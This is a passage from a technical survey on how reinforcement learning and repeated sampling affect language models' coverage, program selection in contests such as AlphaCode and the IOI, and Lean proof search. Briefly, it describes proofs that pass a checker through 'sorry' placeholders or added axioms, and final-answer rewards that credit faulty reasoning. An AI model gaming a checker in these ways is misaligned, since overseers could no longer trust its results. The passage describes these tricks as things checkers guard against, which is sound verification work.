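They also make the stronger claim that the trained model's correct reasoning was already present in the original. Part of their evidence is that the original assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They tested this on only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is very little support for a claim about reasoning in general.

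### Whether coverage measures reasoning

The main objection to this conclusion is that the original model may have reached many of its extra correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also sound. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The original model caught up at large k under ordinary coverage, as Yue and colleagues had found, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training data ended.

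Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding only the final answer should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the attempts is sound, the average GRPO weight is (1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts and −c(α − β)/σ for faulty ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some faulty attempts still earn a reward. They acknowledge that the argument fails if a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers. In their training run, many answers to the easier questions still had flawed reasoning after the model was getting nearly all of those questions right.

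The results depend on another language model to judge the reasoning. That model had only 8 billion parameters and sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution, so it was queried several times and some of the hardest cases were checked by hand. The trained model's advantage was also much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier problem sets, and disappeared on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that luck explains these results, so they read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, it produced at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. These checks suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation, but six competition problems are too few to show how much luck contributes.

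Programming is a better test because lucky passes are much rarer. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting result from the developers of the AceReason-Nemotron model, who reported that training improved coverage for up to 1,024 attempts and gave a lasting lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. So RLVR doesn't always reduce coverage, even when answers are hard to guess.

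The choice of measure also depends on the task. If only the final number matters, the original model's extra matching answers are real successes, but they are less useful to someone who needs a valid derivation.

### How training loses rare solutions

Work from 2026 concentrates on which problems a model can no longer solve after training. Zhou calls this loss of coverage "pass@k inversion" and attributes it mainly to boundary problems, which the original model solves in less than 10% of single attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving in 256 attempts. That puts p between about 0.002 and 0.1. With eight attempts at a problem near the bottom of this range, the model will usually fail every time, so GRPO does not reinforce the rare correct approach. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model more likely to use its usual approaches. The correct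 approach may therefore become too unlikely to appear before GRPO can reinforce it.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhou's measurements are hard to trust. The figures for the original model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two benchmarks, at both 1 and 256 attempts. But Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates, while the matching figures in the earlier paper come from step 150. Zhou also reports that training lost an average of 201 problems of all kinds but 654 boundary problems, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set.

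Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a related explanation with more direct evidence from a training run. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated p is 1/8, and its chance of success in 256 attempts is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. They call this overtraining and argue that it accounts for most updates in ordinary RLVR.

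One success in eight attempts is weaker evidence than this suggests. A problem with p = 0.002 will occasionally be solved once in eight attempts by luck, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 40%. The argument holds for the typical problem with a success, but more attempts can still raise coverage on some of these problems.

As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), the share of problems it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so the later epochs mostly repeated problems it could already do. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have kept almost all of the accuracy and lost less coverage.

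Yuan and colleagues also found that the trained model could solve some problems the original model had failed 256 times, though it eventually lost more problems than it gained. Some of these gains could be luck, since a model with a 0.003 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. There is stronger evidence from an experiment where they trained only on problems with no successes in the current group of eight attempts, and coverage at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes reduced coverage, more so at higher success rates.

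Zhou recommends almost the opposite. His method draws eight attempts from the original model, trains normally on a problem if at least one succeeds, and otherwise keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. He reports coverage of 73.0% at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. Both methods could work, because Zhou's is meant to preserve the model's existing solutions to hard problems, while the other is meant to find new ones. But Zhou's figures contain inconsistencies, so the case for preserving existing solutions needs an independent test.

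Researchers also disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on solutions the model is already likely to produce and may narrow its coverage, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. In the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, coverage was still falling when training ended. The runs may have been too short, but neither shows any sign of recovery. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position in which RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable but may produce new ones on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

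### Newer reasoning models

Ge and colleagues measured the fall in coverage on AIME 2024, described earlier, as part of a wider study of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and a stronger teacher guides it token by token. Single-attempt accuracy improved in all eight student-teacher pairings, but average coverage on four math competitions at 1,024 attempts fell in three of the four math pairings. For one student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell from 87.5% to 83.5% with one teacher and to 85.0% with another.

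On code, the same method improved both accuracy and coverage. One Qwen3 student's single-attempt accuracy rose from 36.6% to 42.7%, and its coverage at the largest number of attempts rose from 52.3% to 70.1%. The gain in coverage was almost three times the gain in accuracy, so the training must have helped with problems that the student had rarely or never solved.

Yue and colleagues found that an older form of distillation, in which the student learns from solutions the teacher has already written, also improved coverage. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had higher coverage than the original model at every sample count on the curve. They attribute this to new ways of reasoning that the student learned from the teacher. Ge and colleagues' math results show that a stronger teacher isn't always enough to improve coverage.

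These studies use fairly small open models, which are cheap enough to run hundreds or thousands of times per problem. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report SWE-bench Verified results for a recent commercial model, GPT-5.4 nano, but only up to eight attempts. With a perfect selector, the seven attempts after the first would eliminate more than a third of the failures, so repeated sampling can still help a model that already solves most of a benchmark.

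## AlphaCode and its successors: selecting programs when the scoring tests are hidden

The coverage figures in the last section assume a perfect selector, which contestants in a programming competition don't have. The organisers also often penalise wrong submissions. Li and colleagues built AlphaCode for this setting. It writes up to a million programs for each problem and submits at most ten.

### From a million programs to ten submissions

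Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode's language models on public code from GitHub and then on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For a new problem, the system works in four steps:

1. It samples up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Each prompt asks for a correct solution and includes a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "divide and conquer", since contestants can't see the real ones.
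2. It runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discards the ones that fail, which is over 99% of them.
3. It sorts the survivors by behaviour. A separate model writes 50 new test inputs, and programs that give the same outputs on all 50 go into the same cluster.
4. It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until one passes or it has made ten submissions. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and takes another program.

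The random tags make samples more varied but somewhat less accurate. When Li and colleagues added tags and ratings to a 1-billion-parameter model, its solve rate fell from 7.7% to 6.8% with 1,000 samples and rose from 18.7% to 19.3% with 100,000, though that gain is within the margin of error.

Discarding the failures in step 2 removes almost no correct programs, because a program that fails an example test is wrong unless the problem accepts several different answers. In that case, a correct program may print something other than the expected output. About a quarter of the validation problems accepted several answers.

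The new inputs in step 3 come without correct outputs, so they can show which programs behave differently but not which are right. Even an invalid input can reveal such a difference.

### Solve rates with ten submissions

Li and colleagues report these 10@k results on the 117 validation problems for models with 41 billion and 1 billion parameters:

| Model and selection | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
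|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B, filtering only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41B, filtering and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| 1B, filtering only | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 1B, filtering and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

On a separate set of 165 test problems, the 41B model with clustering solved 29.6% using 100,000 samples, compared with 27.7% without clustering.

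For both models, clustering with 100,000 samples did about as well as filtering alone with a million. This saves a lot of compute, because running a few thousand short programs on 50 inputs takes much less than generating 900,000 more programs with a language model.

### Four selectors on the same programs

Li and colleagues also plotted the solve rate for four ways of choosing from the 1B model's samples. Picking ten programs at random gave the same solve rate however many samples the model had drawn. Filtering on the example tests made the solve rate rise with the number of samples, and clustering raised it further. A perfect selector did much better than all three.

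The first curve has to be flat, because ten programs picked at random have the same chance of including a correct one whether they come from a pool of a thousand or a million.

An invented problem shows why the other curves separate. Suppose that 1% of the model's programs pass the example tests, and that 5% of those are correct, so p is 0.0005. With 10,000 samples there will be about 100 survivors, including about five correct programs:

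| How the system picks ten programs | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 0.5% |
| At random from the survivors | 40% |
| With a perfect selector | 99% |

A rule that used five of the ten submissions on programs that had failed the example tests would succeed only about 23% of the time. The tests are far from exact, since 95% of the programs that pass them are wrong, but submitting only programs that pass still works much better.

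With filtering alone, drawing more than a few thousand samples doesn't improve the results on this problem. By then, at least ten programs that pass the examples are available to submit, and each still has only a 5% chance of being correct. The curve for the whole benchmark keeps rising because programs that pass the examples are much rarer on some problems, so finding ten takes far more samples.

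Clustering can get past this limit because, on a problem with one right answer per input, correct programs all give the same outputs on every valid input, while wrong programs can be wrong in many different ways. Here the correct programs make up 5% of the survivors. If fewer than ten wrong behaviours are more common than that, the correct cluster will be among the ten largest once there are enough samples, and the system will almost always solve the problem. If ten or more are, the system will almost never submit a correct program, however many samples it draws, whereas ten random picks from the survivors would still succeed 40% of the time.

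This also explains why the 1B model gained nothing from clustering at 1,000 samples. On average, 0.59% of its programs passed the example tests, or about six in 1,000. The system can submit all six, so there is usually nothing to select. With a million samples, about 5,900 programs pass and the system must choose ten of them, so selection matters and clustering added 4.2 points.

The 41B model doesn't fit this account as well. It had only about seven survivors per 1,000 samples, but clustering added 4.1 points on the validation problems and 0.8 on the test problems. Much of the larger gain could be noise, because Li and colleagues had one trained model at this size and ran clustering on just five subsamples for each sample count. They had also tuned the clustering settings on the validation set.

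### AlphaCode in real contests

Li and colleagues then entered AlphaCode's programs in ten contests on Codeforces, a programming competition site, after the contests had ended. They timed submissions as if 7,500 of Google's AI chips had been generating programs throughout each contest. Over three runs, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants. Codeforces has its own full test suites, so these results avoid the benchmark's problem of accepting some programs that are wrong or too slow.

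AlphaCode had a small advantage in its evaluation on problems with several valid answers. Its developers replaced the example output in those problems with the answer that most human solutions gave, which a live contestant couldn't have known. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

When AlphaCode solved a problem within the submission limit, it needed 2.4 submissions on average. Li and colleagues lifted the limit in the second and third runs, and the average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but each solved problem took 28.8 submissions on average. In one run, the system solved one of the easiest problems only after 359 wrong submissions, because the selection procedure had put those programs ahead of a correct one the model had written.

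### AlphaCode 2 needed far fewer samples

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor with the same basic design. The new system used several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a much stronger language model, and wrote only C++. It still drew up to a million samples, filtered them on the example tests and kept the ten largest clusters. The main change to selection was a second fine-tuned Gemini model, which estimated each program's probability of being correct and selected one program from each cluster to submit.

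AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the 77 problems in 12 recent Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants and needed only about 100 samples to match the original's performance with a million.

The AlphaCode 2 report doesn't test the new scoring model separately from the better language models, but the filtering figures suggest that the language models account for most of the saving in samples. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's samples passed the example tests, so a run of 100 samples would leave about five, and the system could submit all of them. With so few samples, the better language models made the later selection steps almost unnecessary. Solving 43% of problems still took a million samples per problem, which left an average of 50,000 after filtering.

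### CodeMonkeys: when the system has to write its own tests

Contest problems come with example tests, but bug reports often don't. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing tests for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model made ten separate attempts at each issue, each producing a repair and a script that tried to reproduce the bug. It could run the script before and after applying the repair and revise both.

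A script written this way can be wrong. For example, it might report an error even after a correct repair. The system therefore ran all ten scripts on all ten repairs and counted how many scripts each repair passed. Ehrlich and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a repair:

- taking the one that passed the most scripts
- showing all ten to the model and asking it to choose
- showing the model only the three that passed the most scripts
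- giving the model the same three and letting it write and run more tests before choosing

The last method worked best and solved 57.4% of the issues. A random choice would have solved 45.8%, and at least one of the ten repairs was correct for 69.8%, so the method achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. Asking the model to choose from all ten repairs worked worse than counting passes, but asking it to choose from the top three worked better.

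The best selector didn't always return the repair with the highest test score. It used the unreliable test score to narrow the field to three repairs, then gathered more evidence about them. This resembles soft selection, but the system didn't choose at random among the top three. The final choice cost only $132 of a total of about $2,300, although writing the test scripts cost another $440.

The method worked less well on repairs from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled their own chosen repairs with those of four leading systems. A random choice from this pool would have solved 60.9% of the issues and a perfect one 80.8%. Their selector solved 66.2%, achieving about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

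### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that relied on an elaborate hand-built method for selecting programs with a later model that mostly did without one. Both attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a six-problem contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

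The earlier system, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model with further training on programming. It drew 10,000 programs for each subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the clusters using the public tests, the generated tests and a learned score, and lowered a cluster's rank each time it submitted one of that cluster's programs. After solving an easy subtask, it ran the programs for harder subtasks on the easy inputs and discarded any whose outputs differed from the successful program's.

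| System and submissions | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 random programs per problem | 156 |
| o1-ioi, 50 chosen programs per problem | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions per problem | 362.14 |
| o3, 50 programs per problem | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360 points. o1-ioi had written programs good enough for gold, but its selection procedure closed only 28% of the score gap between choosing programs at random and having almost unlimited submissions.

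The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no special selection system. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate, which was enough for a gold medal. While working on a solution, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. Much of the checking therefore happened within each attempt, before selection.

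OpenAI also estimated Codeforces ratings. o1-ioi reached 1807 without a selection procedure, 2092 when it discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full procedure. Filtering on the public tests therefore gave 70% of the 407-point gain from selection. o3 reached 2724, a further gain of 510 points.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that o3's own checking was "a more than adequate replacement" for hand-built selection. The scores support this for o1-ioi's selection procedure, but they don't show that selection couldn't help o3, because the paper gives no IOI score for o3 with random or unlimited submissions. It is quite possible that many of the 974 programs o3 didn't submit for each problem would have earned more points.

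### Selection at the 2025 and 2026 olympiads

A group at NVIDIA later measured what o3's results left out. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks at IOI 2025 from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then tried different selectors on the same programs, with 50 submissions per problem:

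| Selection method | Score (out of 600) |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters ranked by majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Clusters ranked by tournament | 446.75 |

In the tournament, the model compared one program from each cluster with programs from ten other clusters and judged which program in each pair was better. Clusters with more wins ranked higher. Selecting programs this way earned a gold medal score, almost 147 points above random choice. The tournament used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as generating the programs did.

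Samadi and colleagues found that AlphaCode's rule of taking the largest cluster first was no better than random choice. They attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. When correct programs are very rare, many clusters of wrong programs are larger than the correct one. However, AlphaCode removes programs that fail the example tests before clustering, and Samadi and colleagues did not, so their comparison may be unfair to the original method.

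Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, did worse than choosing programs at random. This suggests that o3's gold medal score came more from the quality of its programs than from how OpenAI picked them.

The tournament's score rose from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000, but the score with unlimited submissions rose faster. As the pool grew, selection became harder, and good selection could add more points.

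A newer system from the same group makes fewer attempts and uses the judge's feedback. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem in each round, and the system submits ten of them. The IOI judge returns a score for each subtask, and the model sees these scores and some of the earlier programs before writing the next batch. The system reaches the limit of 50 submissions after five rounds.

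The system deliberately picks ten programs that differ from one another. Ten programs built on the same mistake would all fail, and only the best score on each subtask counts, so variety is useful even if it means passing over some programs that look better. The results for the larger of their two models on IOI 2025 were:

| Attempts and submissions | Score (out of 600) |
|---|---|
| One program per problem | 304 |
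| 200 programs, 10 submitted | 343.9 |
| 200 programs, all submitted | 505 |
| Five rounds of up to 200 programs, 10 submitted each time | 502 |

After one round, the system had recovered only a fifth of the gain available from submitting all 200 programs, and ten random submissions would have recovered some of that fifth. The big improvement came from the judge's feedback. This helped less at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge reports only whether a program passed. There the model went from solving 9.0 of 12 problems to solving 9.6.

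This kind of feedback lets the scoring tests partly serve as selection tests, because each submission reveals something about the hidden tests even though the system never sees them. This is fair in a contest where human competitors get the same information, but a system that can submit only one answer couldn't use the feedback.

During IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues then ran a version adapted for the contest, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4, while the best human score was 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports the human score. The problems weren't public beforehand, so the model can't have trained on them, but the run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

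### Whether better models still need selection

Better models need fewer attempts to reach a given score. In tests by Ficek and colleagues on IOI 2025, a single attempt per problem scored about 244 points for gpt-oss-120b and 396 for GLM-5.2, a newer open model. With 5,000 programs per subtask and a tournament, gpt-oss-120b had reached 447 points, so GLM-5.2 achieved about three quarters of that improvement with a single attempt per problem. Some of its advantage may come from memorization, since the problems had been public for months and could have been in its training data.

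A higher p also makes selection easier. If half of a model's programs are correct, a handful of attempts will almost always include a correct one, and the correct programs will probably form the largest cluster. If one in ten thousand is correct, the system needs a huge pool and a very good way to find the correct programs in it. As models improve, more problems move from the second case to the first, but harder problems take their place. Ficek and colleagues' larger model still gained about 200 points from submitting 200 programs instead of one.

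Recent contest results from the leading companies are harder to interpret because the companies have published few details of their methods. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold medal level at the 2025 ICPC World Finals and solved a problem that no university team could, according to Breuer's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). OpenAI solved all twelve problems with a group of general reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

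The same article covers the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, where an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that two of the five were solved by none of the 12 human finalists. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that let it use more computation during the contest. The system had typically solved every problem in earlier contests in under an hour, but The Decoder reports that this time the two hardest problems were still unsolved after two hours and multiple attempts. The system solved one after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest.

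## Sampling formal proofs against a proof checker

The contest systems in the last section had no access to the tests that decided their score, but a system that writes formal proofs can check every attempt with the same proof checker the grader will use. This makes a proof checker the closest thing to an exact verifier that a system can use while answering.

### What acceptance means

A short theorem in Lean, with its proof, looks like this:

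```
theorem square_of_sum (a b : Int) :
    (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which the system may not change. The proof comes after `by`. Here the proof is a single tactic (an instruction to Lean) that proves equations using the rules of algebra. Lean turns tactics into a complete low-level proof, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026, *Fix, Not Just Resample*).

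If Lean accepts a proof, the equation holds for every pair of integers. The false formula (a + b)² = a² + b² would pass tests in which one number of each pair was zero, but Lean would reject any attempted proof. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that running Lean on each proof takes negligible time compared with generating it.

A Lean file can compile without containing a real proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unproved steps, and a file could also assume the theorem as a new axiom. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which ports a verified C compiler to Lean, therefore accepts a proof only if it has exactly the target statement, leaves existing definitions unchanged, builds, and uses no axioms beyond three permitted ones. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover, AxProverBase, that uses a program to check for placeholders and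 extra axioms, then a language model to confirm that the statement is unchanged and look for subtler tricks. The language model can make mistakes, so the full procedure is slightly less exact than the kernel.

### Success rates with independent attempts

Researchers report results for most provers on two benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 problems, mainly from high-school competitions, and 244 of them are in the test set. PutnamBench has grown from 644 to 672 problems, taken from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates.

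The miniF2F results below come from *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They measure coverage, and each attempt is a complete proof written without feedback from Lean.

| Prover | Released | Parameters | 1 attempt | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 72 billion | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
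| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 7 billion | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover | July 2025 | 72 billion | – | 84.0% | 87.7% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 8 billion | – | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 32 billion | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

More attempts usually helped, but slowly. The share of problems the larger DeepSeek model left unsolved fell from 17.6% at 32 attempts to 11.1% at 8,192, or by about a sixth for each tenfold increase in attempts. The larger Goedel model gained nothing when its attempts doubled from 4,096 to 8,192.

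Better models raised scores much more than extra attempts did. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) raised its miniF2F score from 30% with one attempt to 50% with 65,536. Less than a year later, the first *Goedel-Prover* (2025) solved 57.6% with 32 attempts, and its successor's 8-billion-parameter model raised that to 84.6%.

On PutnamBench, the larger DeepSeek model solved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024. The number solved more than doubled because the model started near the bottom of the S-curve described earlier, with nearly all the problems unsolved. The 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 9 problems to 11, so extra attempts add little when p is almost zero on most of a benchmark.

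Lin and colleagues saw coverage at 32 attempts fall late in training, as in the RLVR studies above. They recovered some of the lost coverage by averaging the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version.

### Using Lean's error messages

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the proof failed and why. Independent sampling does not use this information. A system can instead show the model its failed proof with the error message and ask for a revision, which may have a better chance of success than a fresh attempt.

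Lin and colleagues trained their models to revise proofs and allowed up to two revisions per attempt. With 32 attempts, revision raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%, but it also used more tokens. The limit was 40,000 tokens for an attempt with revisions and 30,000 for one without. With 64 attempts and no revisions, the model had a higher total token limit but scored 89.8%, slightly lower than with 32 revised attempts.

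In a further test with up to five revisions and a longer context, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of problems on average, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 plain attempts. With a 128,000-token context for each revised attempt, their total token limit was about a sixtieth of that for the plain attempts, though the difference in actual usage could be smaller. Performance fell significantly when the model revised without seeing the error messages, so the benefit didn't come only from having another try.

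Deng and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off in a system that builds proofs one tactic at a time. At each step, a small model proposes several tactics, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model can repair the ones Lean rejects. They tested it on 1,990 theorems:

| Tactics proposed per step | Repairs allowed per failed tactic | Average time per theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
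| 1 | 0 | 29.7 s | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.3 s | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 116.0 s | 29.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 191.6 s | 33.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 200.5 s | 34.8% |

Repair always helped when the number of proposed tactics stayed the same. With one proposal per step, it was clearly worthwhile because it added almost no time. Starting from five proposals per step, allowing a repair added 3.6 points and took 76 more seconds, while proposing three more tactics added 4.9 points and took 85 more seconds. The extra proposals were a slightly better use of time, probably because the repair model is much slower than the model that proposes tactics.

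For whole proofs of hard theorems, the evidence for feedback is much stronger. Requena and colleagues tried several leading commercial models on 100 PutnamBench problems, and each solved about 5% with 20 independent attempts. AxProverBase revises one proof for up to 50 rounds, records what has failed and can search Lean's mathematical library. Using Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.7% of the full benchmark. When Requena and colleagues added these features one at a time, feedback from Lean gave the largest gain.

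### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A proof checker can also verify parts of a proof. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas (intermediate results), and the model has a 20% chance of proving each one per attempt. If the chances are independent, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,100 attempts. If the system works on each lemma separately and keeps every proof that Lean accepts, it needs about 25 attempts on average, and each attempt is shorter. This approach is riskier with an inexact verifier, because one wrongly accepted lemma could invalidate the whole proof.

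To find the right lemmas, *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft a blueprint, which is a plan of lemmas and the connections between them. The system tries to prove the lemmas in parallel, then revises the blueprint in response to failures. Some proposed lemmas are false, and the prover can show this by proving their negations. In one Putnam problem, the blueprint relied on the claim that every non-decreasing, completely multiplicative integer-valued function is a power function. The prover disproved it with the zero function, and the next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. The system disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

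Chung and colleagues compared three methods using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The PutnamBench figures are for a random sample of 200 problems:

| Method | miniF2F | PutnamBench sample |
|---|---|---|
| 32 independent proofs | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| 32 attempts using Lean's feedback and library search | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| One blueprint with up to eight revisions | 99.2% | 76.0% |

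The blueprint system solved half of the PutnamBench sample with a budget of about 7 million tokens per problem, while the feedback system needed several times as many to do about as well. Independent sampling solved less than 10% of the sample, but it probably used far fewer tokens than the longest feedback runs, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with the same maximum budget.

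### Both benchmarks are now saturated

Chung and colleagues solved all 244 miniF2F test problems in June 2026, after giving their system informal proofs for the last two. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had already solved 243. PutnamBench took a little longer:

| System | Date | Model | Budget per problem | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion parameters | 1,024 independent proofs | 7% |
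| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 32 billion parameters | 32 independent proofs | 7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 32 billion parameters | 184 attempts with revisions | 13% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | size undisclosed | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip | 88% |
| AxProverBase | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 rounds | 55% |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 284 billion parameters | one blueprint, up to 16 revisions | 76% |
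| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | size undisclosed | up to $1,469 | 100% |

Requena and colleagues report that AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 56%. *Numina Fuse* (2026) records that by 30 September 2026, the PutnamBench leaderboard listed five systems as having solved all 672 problems.

Aleph's score rose with its budget. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports 500 of 660 problems solved with a limit of $100 per problem. The company says it then solved 137 of the 172 remaining problems, which included 12 new ones, by raising the limit to $300 and favoring more expensive models. In the run that solved every problem, described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the average cost was about $74 per problem. Each problem began with a $100 limit and only the failures got a larger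 one, which saves money but requires a way to tell which problems have been solved.

Some older Putnam problems have well-known solutions that models may have seen in training, but that can't explain the results on new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the 2025 competition and the other four over the following days. Harder benchmarks are also appearing, such as lean-eval, hosted by Lean, where the same company's prover leads with 264 problems solved.

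### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can't detect a mistranslated problem. If a problem covers all real numbers but its translation covers only non-negative ones, Lean will accept a proof of the easier theorem, and sampling more proofs won't correct the translation.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems and found that the formal and informal versions differed in more than half. Many formal versions were easier because they left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. Some included the answer that the competition had asked for. Another 16 were impossible to prove, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. The paper corrected over 300 statements. A high score on the original benchmark is still evidence that a system can prove formal theorems, but it overstates how well the system would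 do in the competitions.

PutnamBench had errors too. Logical Intelligence says Aleph produced 15 counterexamples while working through it. A correctly translated theorem can't have a counterexample, so the statements they disprove were presumably mistranslated.

Mistranslated statements are especially common among the problems a prover fails to solve. When Lin and colleagues had people inspect a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier training set, over 80% were mistranslated. A problem that remains unsolved after thousands of attempts may therefore be false as stated, in which case p is exactly zero.

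If a system starts from a problem in ordinary language, it has to translate the problem itself, and no exact verifier exists for that step. Lean can check only that the translation is well formed, so developers often ask a language model to judge its meaning. Ospanov and colleagues compared such judgements with those of human experts on the original miniF2F test problems:

| Translation model | Translations drawn per problem | Correct according to a language model | Correct according to humans |
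|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

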